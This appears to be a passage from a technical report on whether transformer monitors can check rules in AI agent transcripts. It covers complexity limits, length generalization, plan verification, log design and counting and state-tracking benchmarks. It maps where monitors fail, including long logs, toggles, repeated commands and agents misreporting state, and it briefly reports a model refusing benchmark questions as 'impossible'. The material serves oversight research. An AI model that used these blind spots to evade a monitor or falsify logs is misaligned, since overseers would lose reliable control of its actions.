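The login protocol doesn't need the self-reference level either. A system needs that level only if repeating some fixed sequence of events makes its state cycle, so that the state depends on whether the number of repetitions is odd or even, or on a similar remainder. The dry-run command has this property, since one use turns the mode on and the next turns it off. In the login protocol, a successful login during the sequence puts any unlocked account in the same state, whatever state it was in before. Without a successful login, a logged-out account can't return to "logged in", and the failure count can only rise until the account locks. Either way, the state at the end of each repetition soon stops changing.

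A transformer can therefore check the protocol with lookups. If the agent tries to log in only while logged out, the account locks exactly when three login attempts in a row fail with no logout between them. For each failed login, one layer looks up the latest earlier login attempt or logout, and marks the failed login "second in a row" if that event was also a failure. The next layer repeats the lookup and marks the failed login "third in a row" if it finds a failure marked "second in a row". A third layer checks whether any event is marked "third in a row". Another head finds the latest successful login or logout, which shows whether the agent is logged in.

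This method distinguishes the two transcripts with the same counts. When the agent logs in, logs out and then fails three times, the method marks the last failure "third in a row". When the agent fails twice, logs in, logs out and then fails once, the method leaves the last failure unmarked because a logout comes right before it.

The same protocol can be harder or easier to check depending on what the log records. If logins and logouts both appeared only as "session toggled", the monitor would have to determine whether the number of toggles was odd or even, which requires the self-reference level. If each error message gave the number of attempts left, the monitor could detect the lock from a single entry.

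### Why the theorems seem to disagree

The dry-run command is an example of parity, and published theorems appear to contradict one another about whether a transformer can compute parity. Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer can't if each head attends to only one position. The proof fixes some input symbols so that the heads attend mostly to those, and the output then depends on only a few of the remaining symbols. Parity depends on every symbol, so the model must get some inputs wrong.

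Hahn also has a weaker result about softmax attention. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, no position gets more than about 1/n of a head's attention, so changing one event changes the head's output elsewhere by at most about 1/n. If the rest of the network can magnify small differences only by a limited factor, the final output also changes by at most about 1/n. The model could still be right every time, but because one extra toggle reverses the right answer, its margin must shrink as the transcript grows.

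Neither argument applies to the eight-layer construction. Its heads can average over the whole text, which a head limited to one position cannot do. Its precision also grows with the input length, so rounding does not erase a difference of 1/n. Hard attention then amplifies that difference by selecting the top-scoring position, however small its lead.

| Attention | Precision | Login protocol | Dry-run toggle | Swaps among five accounts |
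|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position per head | Fixed | Yes | No | No |
| Softmax, as in Li and Cotterell | Fixed | No | No | No |
| Averaging hard attention | Log | Yes | Yes | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

Softmax attention does worse on the login protocol than a head that always selects one position. At fixed precision, only the single-position head can reliably pick out the latest of many similar events. This limit depends on how the hardware adds numbers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that Nowak and colleagues showed in 2026 that softmax attention can go beyond the write-once level at fixed precision if it adds floating-point numbers from left to right and rounds as it goes.

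For transcripts of realistic length, log precision is probably a better guide than fixed precision to what some setting of the weights could compute. Li and Cotterell argue that fixed precision is more realistic, since real models do use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, but their limit takes effect only when transcripts grow long enough to exhaust the precision. Even in bfloat16, an equal share of attention doesn't round to zero in any real transcript. Log precision also requires few bits. Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits, which fits in the 32-bit adding step, though not in bfloat16.

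Hahn's shrinking margin may be the better guide to training, given that the small transformers of Altabaa and colleagues failed to learn parity.

### What rests on an unproved assumption

Fixed-precision transformers provably cannot track swaps among five accounts in a single pass over arbitrarily long transcripts. The proof for log precision assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1, which *Ceiling of a Task* calls the only unproved assumption behind its own results. The November 2026 hierarchy makes the same assumption. No proof or refutation of it seems to have appeared by the first week of December.

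By the usual measures, theorists are far from proving that TC0 ≠ NC1. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues listed it as a big open problem to show that TC0 does not contain all of NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP is much larger than NC1, so proving TC0 ≠ NC1 would settle that problem too. The known lower bounds on circuit size are also small. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) gives a new bound for general circuits with two-input gates, showing that some problem with inputs of length N needs at least on the order of N(log N)^η gates, where η is a small positive constant. That is barely more than linear. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require ruling out circuits of every polynomial size, though only at constant depth.

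By another measure, the gap between known lower bounds and those needed to prove TC0 ≠ NC1 is narrow. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that the separation would follow if, for every constant c above 1, certain NC1-complete problems needed at least n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires at every sufficiently large depth d. Theorists can prove a bound of this form, but only for c of about 2.41.

The AI-written proofs of November 2026 established VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, but they have not settled whether TC0 and NC1 differ. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes P versus NP as still open on December 3. An earlier post there explains that VP ≠ VNP does not imply the corresponding separation for ordinary Boolean circuits. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1,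 because both classes lie inside P.

If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, this argument against tracking five accounts would fail, but transformers still might not be able to track them. TC0 is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so an ordinary transformer may be unable to solve some problems in TC0.

### Comparing all pairs after October 2026

Widely believed hardness assumptions can turn out to be false, as did one used to argue against models that need less compute than the transformer. Standard attention compares every position with every other, so its compute grows with n², where n is the sequence length. Many newer designs are sub-quadratic, meaning their compute grows more slowly. The argument was that such models must fail at some tasks that involve comparing all pairs.

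Suppose a rule requires every two software releases to have at least one reviewer in common. Finding a violation, a pair of releases with no shared reviewer, is the orthogonal vectors problem. The strong exponential-time hypothesis (SETH) implies that no algorithm can solve this problem for n releases in time n^(2−ε), for any ε > 0, once the number of possible reviewers grows faster than log n. If SETH holds, a model that runs in time n^1.9 therefore cannot check the rule at every length.

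SETH is false because it implies the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which is also false. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to make it true. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted ETH in October with an algorithm that takes time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), apart from a polynomial factor.

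The argument against sub-quadratic models therefore rests on a false premise. Its conclusion may still be true because, as Computational Complexity points out, the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their consequences false. The new SAT algorithm doesn't by itself give a faster way to find two releases without a common reviewer. Anyone who wants to keep the argument now has to assume directly that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard.

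A related conjecture, that finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero takes about n² steps, was also disproved in October, when Anthropic found an algorithm that takes n^1.9992. Finding such a triple is the same task as finding an invoice that an agent has split into two payments. For a million events, the smaller exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead. The single-layer limit that Sanford and colleagues proved for such triples still holds, because the proof uses a communication argument and does not depend on the conjecture.

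The argument never covered every rule about pairs, either. For example, an ordinary program can find an invoice paid twice by sorting the invoice numbers and comparing neighbors, which takes about n log n steps. The TC0 limit on tracking swaps is also unaffected, since it concerns depth, not running time.

### What the limit means at one length

The TC0 limit applies to a fixed-depth transformer that must be correct at every input length, and it doesn't rule out anything at a single length. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) analyzes a similar problem through the size of the smallest circuit of a given depth that solves it at each input length. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no polynomial can bound that size at all lengths, but this result doesn't give the size needed for a transcript with 1,000 swaps.

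If TC0 ≠ NC1, small constant-depth circuits must fail at infinitely many lengths, but they might still succeed at infinitely many others. *Ceiling of a Task* needs a stronger assumption to show that they fail at all but finitely many lengths. It does address the objection that only contrived inputs are hard, by showing that if TC0 ≠ NC1, then at infinitely many lengths these circuits can extract almost nothing about the final arrangement from a random sequence of updates. Most agent logs, however, contain nothing like a long random sequence of swaps.

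If one layer could do one round of combining updates in pairs, a model with d layers could combine 2ᵈ updates. A session with 1,438 tool calls, all of them swaps, would take 11 rounds, and a million updates would take 20. Each combination joins two arrangements of five credentials, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs, few enough for a large model's feedforward network to store as a table. A model with dozens of layers could therefore track the five accounts through any transcript that companies now record, if training produced the necessary weights. A model that had learned only the first ten rounds would be right for up to 1,024 swaps but could fail on longer sequences.

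## Why training on short transcripts may not carry over to long ones

Training adjusts a transformer's weights until its verdicts on the training transcripts are right, but many different sets of weights can produce those verdicts. Suppose every training transcript has 1,000 tokens, each email has one marked token, and the rule allows 20 emails. A model that checks whether more than 2% of the tokens are marked gets every training verdict right. On a transcript of 10,000 tokens, the same check would allow 200 emails. Some weights would count correctly at every length, but they fit this training data no better.

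A bigger model doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters were trained to add 15-digit numbers and then could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did carry over to 60-digit ones.

### Programs that only count

Theorists use C-RASP, a small programming language built around counting, to predict which tasks carry over. A C-RASP program computes values at every position in a text. It can test which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far that meet some condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine tests with "and" and "not". One version can also look back a fixed number of positions, or test properties of a position's number, such as whether it is odd or even. The program's answer is the result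 of its last test at the last position.

Suppose an agent may close a file only if it opened it earlier, and each close needs its own open. This program checks the rule for one file:

```
opens(i)     = number of "open" events up to position i
closes(i)    = number of "close" events up to position i
bad(i)       = closes(i) > opens(i)
bad_count(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where bad(j) is true
pass(i)      = bad_count(i) is 0
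```

The log "open, close, close, open" has equal numbers of opens and closes, but it fails. At the third event there have been two closes and only one open, so bad_count becomes 1 and stays there. The program works for logs of any length. It could also check that the agent never holds more than four connections open at once if it tested that opens(i) − closes(i) is at most 4 at every position.

### The length-generalization theorem

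*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if an idealized learner chooses a transformer's weights, the transformer generalizes to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program.

For each context length n, this learner looks at the transformers that are right on every input of up to n/2 symbols and picks one with the lowest complexity, or nearly the lowest. Complexity is the sum of the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of any attention that depends on position alone. By the theorem, if the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n symbols, twice the length the learner checked.

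The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves finitely many algorithms that the transformers could be running. Every wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are that long, so eventually only correct algorithms remain. The theorem does not give the length at which this happens.

Nobody has proved the converse, that transformers fail to generalize on every task without a C-RASP program. Huang and colleagues prove a related result about limit transformers, the idealized models behind their theorem. If no limit transformer can do a task, the learner needs ever more complex transformers as inputs grow, and generalization fails once the test inputs are long enough relative to the training inputs. But limit transformers might do some tasks that C-RASP cannot express.

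The experiments fit the converse well. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The tests included 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. The models generalized on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that provably have none. Older measures of difficulty, such as circuit complexity, predicted the results less well. The setup somewhat favored success, because the researchers chose training settings by how well the models did on strings of up to 100 symbols.

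### Why parity and flip-flops fall outside

No C-RASP program can compute parity. We can see why with a program that ignores positions and a log that contains only dry-run toggles. The count of all toggles rises by one at each step. When the program compares such counts, one side eventually stays ahead, so the result of the comparison stops changing. A count that depends on that result then either rises steadily or stays constant, and the same argument applies to the next comparison. Beyond some length, the program's answer never changes, but the correct answer changes with every toggle.

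Testing whether positions are odd or even would make the program work on this log. The test no longer helps if equally long runs of irrelevant events separate the toggles. With the right spacing, the toggles fall all on odd positions or all on even ones, and looking back a fixed distance never reaches another toggle.

The flip-flop task is to report the most recently written value and ignore anything irrelevant after it. This is the overwrite level of state tracking, which an attention head can handle by favoring later positions. But the idealized learner penalizes attention that depends on position over long distances, and short training inputs contain no evidence about how such attention should behave at distances longer than the inputs themselves.

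Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program solves the task. If one did, a few extra lines would turn it into a program that detects two "on" writes with only irrelevant events between them. They show that C-RASP can't detect such a pair by extending a theorem Krebs proved in 2008 about a closely related logic.

The same result implies that no C-RASP program can check the login protocol. In logs where failed logins always come in pairs and the agent logs out right after every successful login, a violation occurs exactly when one pair of failures follows another with only reads between them, which is the pattern that C-RASP can't detect. Three layers of lookups can check the protocol at every length, as the previous section described, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training on short logs would produce them. A C-RASP program could look back far enough if the relevant events were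 always within a fixed distance of each other, but in agent transcripts, hundreds of reads may separate them.

### Checking a plan

The closest theoretical model of checking an action log is plan verification, which Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) study in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*. A plan is a sequence of actions, each with preconditions (facts that must hold before it) and effects (facts it makes true or false). Given the initial state, the plan and a goal, the verifier must decide whether each action's preconditions held when it occurred and whether the final state meets the goal. A monitor that checks whether an agent wrote to a file only while holding a lock does much the same, usually without a goal to check.

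Sarrof and colleagues divide planning problems into four classes.

| Class | What the actions can do | Example from a log | How to tell whether a fact holds | In C-RASP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Only make facts true | Granting permissions that nobody can revoke | It held at the start, or some action made it true | Always |
| Well-formed | Make facts true or false, and every listed effect is a real change | Opening closed files and closing open ones | Count the actions that made it true and those that made it false | Always |
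| STRIPS, the standard planning formalism | Make facts true or false, even if nothing changes | Setting a flag that may already be set | Find the last action that set or cleared it | Not always |
| Conditional effects | Have effects that depend on the current state | Toggling a mode | May depend on the whole history | Not always |

The proof for well-formed problems constructs a counting program, which identifies each action from the few tokens that spell it out. For each fact, the program counts the actions so far that made the fact true and subtracts those that made it false. Because every effect is a real change, the two kinds of action must alternate, so the difference shows whether the fact currently holds. The program then checks each action's preconditions against the facts just before it and counts the actions that were not allowed. The plan passes if this count is zero and the goal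 facts hold at the end. An action that breaks the rules could make later counts wrong, but the counts are correct up to the first such action, which is enough to reject the plan.

For the other two classes, Sarrof and colleagues give examples that no C-RASP program can handle. With STRIPS, three actions are enough to reproduce the flip-flop task, one that switches something on, one that switches it off and one that does nothing. For conditional effects, they use Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light toggles it and its neighbors, and show that a verifier for the puzzle could solve parity.

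C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, but a long transcript mentions files and suppliers that no training transcript contained. Sarrof and colleagues add an operation that tests whether the names at two places match. A program in the extended language, C\*-RASP, can count the earlier actions on the same file as the current one, whatever the file is called. The guarantee for delete-free and well-formed problems then extends to longer inputs that mention more objects. In training, the researchers randomly shift the numbers that identify objects, so the model sees all the names it will need even though each example contains only a few.

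### How trained verifiers did

Sarrof and colleagues tested these predictions by training eight-layer transformers from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions, half of them valid, and testing them on plans of 101 to 200. The model had to give its verdict at once, as a monitor does in a single pass. The researchers used two versions of each of three problems:

- In Colors, actions add colors to bags and remove them. The well-formed version forbids adding a color that is already in the bag or removing one that isn't, and the STRIPS version allows both.
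- In Heavy Grippers, a robot moves balls between rooms. One version is well-formed and the other is delete-free.
- Lights Out uses a 5 × 5 grid. One version has conditional effects. The well-formed version has a separate action for each light and each combination of on and off among that light and its neighbors, 512 actions in all.

| Problem | Test plans | Well-formed version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
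| Colors | 181–200 actions, 15 objects | 99.3% | 63.5% (STRIPS) |
| Colors | 100 actions, 15 objects | 99.5% | 66.6% (STRIPS) |
| Heavy Grippers | 180–199 actions, 140 objects | 98.1% | 90.1% (delete-free) |
| Lights Out | 101–200 actions | Near-perfect | Chance (conditional effects) |

Guessing gives 50%. The 63.5% may overstate the STRIPS version's performance, since Sarrof and colleagues left out one of its four training runs, which had failed to learn even the short plans. The runs they kept were nearly perfect on plans of up to 100 actions, so a test at the training lengths would have revealed no problem. On Lights Out with conditional effects, however, the model never did better than chance, even on short plans.

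The second row of the table isolates the effect of having more objects than in training. The plans had 100 actions, which is within the training range, but the STRIPS version still fell to 66.6%. A monitor may therefore do worse on a transcript of familiar length if the agent works with unusually many files or accounts.

Accuracy fell to 90% on the delete-free robot problem, even though its counting program is even simpler than the well-formed problem's. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees success only beyond some unknown training length.

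### A firewall that commands turn on and off

Suppose an agent is allowed to download files only while the firewall is on. The firewall starts on, and the log records "enable" and "disable" commands.

If the system rejects commands that would change nothing, "disable" can occur only when the firewall is on and "enable" only when it is off. A monitor can then find the firewall's state by starting at 1, adding the number of enables and subtracting the number of disables. The result is 1 if the firewall is on and 0 if it is off. The program that checked opens and closes needs only small changes to check every download this way.

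If the system accepts repeated commands, the same count can be wrong:

| Log | Count | State according to the count | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| disable, enable, disable | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | Off | Off |
| disable, disable, enable | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | Off | On |

Only the last command matters in the second kind of system, so this is the flip-flop task. A more elaborate count wouldn't help, because the proof rules out every C-RASP program. A trained monitor might still do well on transcripts of the same length as its training transcripts, as the STRIPS verifiers did.

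Whoever designs the log can often remove the difficulty. If the system marks a repeated command as "no change", the monitor can leave it out and count the rest. A more general method is to record the old and new value with every change. The firewall is on if the following sum equals 1:

(1 if it started on) + (entries whose new value is "on") − (entries whose old value is "on").

In the second log above, the entries would be "on to off", "off to off" and "off to on". The sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is correct. Repeated commands no longer affect the sum, because an entry like "on to on" adds one and subtracts one.

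Recording the old state along with the new one also works for harder systems. If the log says only "dry-run mode toggled", the monitor has to work out whether the number of toggles is odd or even, which is a parity task. An entry such as "dry-run mode changed from off to on" lets it count instead. For the administrator credential that moves among five accounts, naming only the new holder still leaves a flip-flop task. If each entry names both the old and the new holder, the monitor can find the credential by counting arrivals and departures at each account. The well-formed version of Lights Out has a similar advantage because the name of each action includes the state of the lights just before it.

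The best option is for the system to record the current state with each action that the rule restricts, as in "download, firewall off", so that a single entry shows the violation. With any of these methods, the system that holds the state has to write these fields, because an agent may falsely state that the firewall was on.

### How long the training transcripts must be

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) give the first estimates of the training length that Huang and colleagues' theorem does not specify. They ask how large N must be for two transformers that nearly agree on all inputs of up to N symbols to nearly agree on all longer inputs too. A trained model that nearly agrees up to length N with a transformer that computes the right answer is then nearly right at every length.

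For one layer, their bound on N is proportional to

L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε²

unless a separate term that depends on numerical precision is larger. Here L measures the size of the weights, S is the number of different symbols, ε is the permitted error, Δ is the period of any repeating position pattern, and τ is how far back the model can look by position. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the bound by 64. For two layers, the bound can grow exponentially with the size of the weights in the first layer.

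For any long input, the proof constructs a short one that both models process in almost the same way. With one layer, the short input only needs to have about the same proportions of symbols as the long one, because attention takes averages. As this argument predicts, the error of small transformers trained on three synthetic tasks leveled off as the test inputs grew, and it leveled off at a lower value when the training inputs were longer.

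These upper bounds are far too loose to set a training length for a real monitor. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor S⁶ alone is 10³⁰.

For C-RASP programs in general, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program. Yang and colleagues prove this for programs with just two levels of counting. Such a program can check whether the numbers of different symbols solve a system of polynomial equations. If a computable bound existed, one could find out whether the equations have a whole-number solution by trying every string up to that length, but no algorithm can decide this for every system. When the transformer has fixed precision, there is a bound that is exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case training needs inputs that long.

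For simple rules, the number of training examples needed is a better guide than the worst case. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this number, starting from an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP prediction. If a log contains at most k toggles, a program can check whether their number is even by listing the even numbers up to k, so the task is in C-RASP for any fixed k. Yet transformers fail to generalize on it even at k = 50. The paper shows that the number of examples sufficient for this task grows exponentially with k, while the number sufficient for checking whether a count exceeds k grows only polynomially. This doesn't prove that parity needs so many examples, but it fits the failures. It also suggests that checking a limit of 20 emails is much easier to learn than checking whether an agent has toggled a mode an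 even number of times, even if there are never more than 50 toggles.

Using longer training examples can also reduce the number needed. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies fixed-precision transformers trained on random strings. Below a certain string length C, which depends on the task and the model, its theorem gives no guarantee, however many examples are used. Just above C, the theorem requires an enormous number of examples, because very few random strings of that length contain the whole sequence of events that separates the right algorithm from a wrong one. With two symbols and C = 20, increasing the string length from 20 to 40 cuts the required number of examples by a factor of at least 500,000.

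Henry and colleagues found the same pattern in small trained transformers. With the total number of training tokens fixed, training on fewer, longer strings often gave better results on inputs five times as long. They caution that their bounds predict rates of growth, not realistic numbers for actual models. But a developer who trains a monitor on synthetic violations would probably do better to generate some long transcripts than to add more short ones. Short transcripts may never include two failed logins, a logout and another failure, and without such cases a model that ignores logouts can look perfect.

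### Large pretrained models

None of these theorems was proved for the kind of model that companies deploy as a monitor. Huang and colleagues assume a learner that fits every possible input up to some length, whereas real training uses a sample of inputs and adjusts the weights gradually. Their theorem covers models that learn a separate vector for each position or use no position information. Most current language models instead use rotary encodings, which mark positions by rotating vectors. Sarrof and colleagues leave these encodings to future work. The theorems also assume that the model answers without writing out any reasoning.

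Pretraining could help, since a model that has seen documents of hundreds of thousands of tokens may not have to extrapolate to the length of an agent transcript. But few of those documents are likely to have required the model to work out an exact state from thousands of updates, so a long transcript may still contain far more relevant events than any training example did. There is some evidence that the limits survive pretraining. Izzo and colleagues cite a 2025 study of copying and retrieval by Veitsman and colleagues, which found that the theoretical limitations carried over to practice.

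The theory is most useful for deciding what to test in a particular monitor. A rule without a C-RASP program, such as the login protocol, needs tests on transcripts with many more relevant events, and longer gaps between them, than the training transcripts had. A rule with a C-RASP program needs the same tests, because nobody knows how long the training transcripts must be for the guarantee to hold.

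## How current models score on counting, aggregation and state-tracking tests

Current language models lose track of counts and state well before any known theorem implies they must. Most can't count beyond about 50 identical items, and some can't follow five swaps among four objects unless they reason in writing first. The theory predicts which tasks are harder better than it predicts the length at which a model will fail.

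### Counting identical items

The simplest test of counting uses a string such as "a, a, a, a". In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the letters in such strings, starting with one letter and adding more until the model failed. The models had no tools and had to reply with a single number, though many could reason first. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which its answers are wrong more often than right.

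The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4. The median model stopped counting after 0.045% of its context window, the longest input it accepts. Median capacity rose from 35 for the four models from 2023 to 56 for models released in 2026, while the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 622, but the newer Claude Opus 5 counted only to 179.

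Accuracy drops suddenly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity. Beyond that point, many answers are round numbers, and some are wrong by exactly 100. A monitor that has lost count may therefore report a plausible total, with nothing in its output to show that the total is a guess.

In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan tested 126 model variants on Stable Counting Capacity, a slightly more lenient measure that allowed an average error of up to 5%. They proposed that a model has a limited number of internal states that stand for counts, much like fingers, and starts guessing when it runs out.

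The evidence in the later version is more mixed. In six open models, the early layers still carry a signal that rises with the true count beyond the model's capacity, though more weakly than before. By the last layer, the signal falls as the count rises. These models therefore seem to retain some information about the count but fail to turn it into an answer. Dai and Fan now hypothesize that counting measures a more general ability to keep a running summary that changes at every step and isn't recorded in any single token. In support of this, counting capacity correlates with the length of the tasks that agents can complete, even after adjusting for general capability, but that result covers only 24 models.

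Rounding doesn't explain most of these failures, which happen well below 128, the lowest count at which bfloat16 rounding has to make neighboring counts indistinguishable. The format of the text also affects results more than it should if precision were the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. However, the ranking of 16 models stayed much the same across 11 such formats.

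The counting theory does not rule out higher scores either, since large models are wide enough to produce exact counts far above 50. The shortfall more likely comes from what the models have learned.

Enforcing a limit of 20 emails is easier than this test because a monitor only has to tell whether the count exceeds 20, but harder because the emails are scattered among other events. When Dai and Fan mixed the counted items with others, the six open models, answering immediately, were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily in uniform strings.

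Written reasoning helps little when the items are identical, because a model can't tie a note such as "37 so far" to a particular place in the text. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Real payments and emails usually differ from one another, which makes them easier to tally. Dai and Fan also asked three models that could count only 89, 115 and 352 identical items to keep a running total of positive and negative amounts, each on its own line. Two were still accurate at 320 amounts, the most tested, and the third was accurate up to 276.

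### Counting things that first have to be classified

A monitor usually has to decide which events are relevant before it can count them. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests both steps together. In its synthetic half, the input is filled with short texts that are easy to classify, each with a user ID and a date. The model has to work out, for example, which label is most common, how many texts have a certain label, or whether a label became more common after some date. The other half uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, with questions about dice rolls and spells that fans had counted by hand.

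Numerical answers earn partial credit equal to 0.75 to the power of the error, so an answer off by one gets 0.75 and one off by five gets 0.24. Even so, most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. On single episodes of the show, which average 55,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored about 59% and Claude Sonnet 4 about 51%.

Many of the failures on longer inputs are missing answers. At 256,000 tokens on the synthetic half:

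- GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of all questions.
- GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all questions. In many of its refusals, it described the task as impossible or intractable.
- Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on shorter inputs, returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it ran out of tokens while reasoning.

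All three are older than the GPT-6 models tested on StateBench, so these scores may understate what current models can do. The scores also make GPT-5.2 look worse than it would be as a monitor, because the operator knows from a refusal, unlike from a wrong total, to check the transcript some other way.

The models mostly struggled to find and combine the relevant texts, and classifying them was only a small part of the problem. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to each text, the scores of four models rose by 0.79 to 10.9 points. They also tested a simple agent that let GPT-5 search the show's transcripts and run code in up to five steps. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 did when reading the transcripts directly.

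The models do much worse on these questions than theory suggests. Transformers should be able to learn to compare two counts and carry that over to longer inputs, so these questions should be among the easier ones. But the theorems concern a single pass, while most of these models wrote out long reasoning. A refusal or an exhausted token budget also doesn't show what a single pass could have computed.

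### StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, which tests the four levels of state tracking separately. Each problem gives starting values for up to 16 variables and a scratch variable, followed by between 8 and 64,000 assignments. The model must report the final values.

The four versions of a problem differ as little as possible. The generator writes a sequence that mixes swaps with ordinary assignments, then derives the easier versions from it. Suppose a swap changes x from 2 to 7. The self-reference version adds 5 to x instead, and the overwrite version sets x to 7. In the write-once version, every assignment repeats the variable's starting value, so any one of them gives the answer. All four versions have the same number of variables and assignments in the same places.

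**Models trained on the task.** The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Some were transformers, and others used Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a fixed-size memory after every token. The models had to give the final values without reasoning first.

The transformers learned the write-once and overwrite levels at the training lengths. Those with rotary position encodings stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while those without position encodings began to fail once sequences exceeded 256 assignments. The transformers didn't fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet learned all four levels at the training lengths and stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments on every level except swaps.

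These results only partly fit the theory. Swaps were the hardest level for transformers, as the hierarchy predicts, but the predicted limit applies to arbitrarily long inputs. Combining 256 updates in pairs takes only eight rounds, so a moderately deep transformer might well manage it with suitable weights. Gated DeltaNet learned the same sequences, so the data had enough information to learn from. The experiment can't show whether the transformers were too shallow or training failed to find weights that would work.

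The C-RASP boundary didn't show up clearly either. The write-once level has C-RASP programs and the overwrite level in general does not, yet the transformers with rotary encodings got about equally far on both. So having a C-RASP program doesn't guarantee that a monitor trained on 256 updates will handle 64,000. This result doesn't refute the theorem, which doesn't cover rotary encodings or specify how long the training sequences must be.

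The researchers also asked four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) to write out the final values. All four did well on the two easier levels, but their accuracy on self-reference and swaps fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

StateBench problems take roughly 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, so the models failed on problems with somewhere between 400 and 4,300 assignments. The longest coding-agent sessions have a comparable number of tool calls, but few of those calls are likely to change the same small set of variables, so a typical agent transcript of 64,000 tokens should be much easier to follow than a StateBench problem of the same length.

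The paper describes the four as reasoning models but does not report how much they reasoned, whether they had tools, or which text format they received. They probably couldn't run code, since a short script would solve every problem. If they reasoned, the single-pass theorems do not apply to their results.

The pattern of errors suggests that the TC0 limit isn't the main cause, because that limit concerns only swaps and the models also failed on self-reference.

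The two harder levels both have high sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final answer. The median is about 75% for these levels and 8% for the two easier ones. Hahn's argument predicts shrinking margins for highly sensitive tasks, so these tasks may be hard to learn even when a transformer can express them. The models trained on swaps were less accurate on the more sensitive sequences.

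Highly sensitive tasks also occur outside artificial tests. The researchers measured the sensitivity of short Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and found clusters near the bottom and top of the scale. A monitor that must predict what an agent's script did may therefore need to do the harder kind of state tracking, even if the rule it enforces is simple.

**The effect of format.** StateBench presents each problem in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet entries and people moving between rooms. It measures the effect of format only on open pretrained models, not on the frontier models, and found a large effect. Some small models got nearly every write-once problem right when the assignments appeared as "magic numbers" hidden in an essay, but did little better than chance when the same assignments appeared as spreadsheet entries. Models with 7 billion parameters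 also handled long inputs better in the essay format.

The main results for these open models use each model's best format, so they overstate how well the models do on other formats. Even with the best format, the 7-billion-parameter models scored only about 90% on the overwrite level and were at chance on swaps at every length. An operator can't assume that a monitor tested on one log format will do as well on another.

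### Swaps among four objects

A smaller test better separates formal limits from gaps in training. Dai and Fan placed four objects in four locations, listed a series of swaps, and asked where one of the objects from the last swap ended up. The TC0 limit does not apply to this test, as with the four accounts in the earlier section.

The table shows how many identical items four of the models could count, and how many swaps they could follow, before they were wrong more often than right.

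| Model | Items, no reasoning | Items, with reasoning | Swaps, no reasoning | Swaps, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 580 | 620 | 131 | At least 328 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 364 | 364 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 | 4 | At least 700 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | At least 70 | None reliably | About 31, uncertain |

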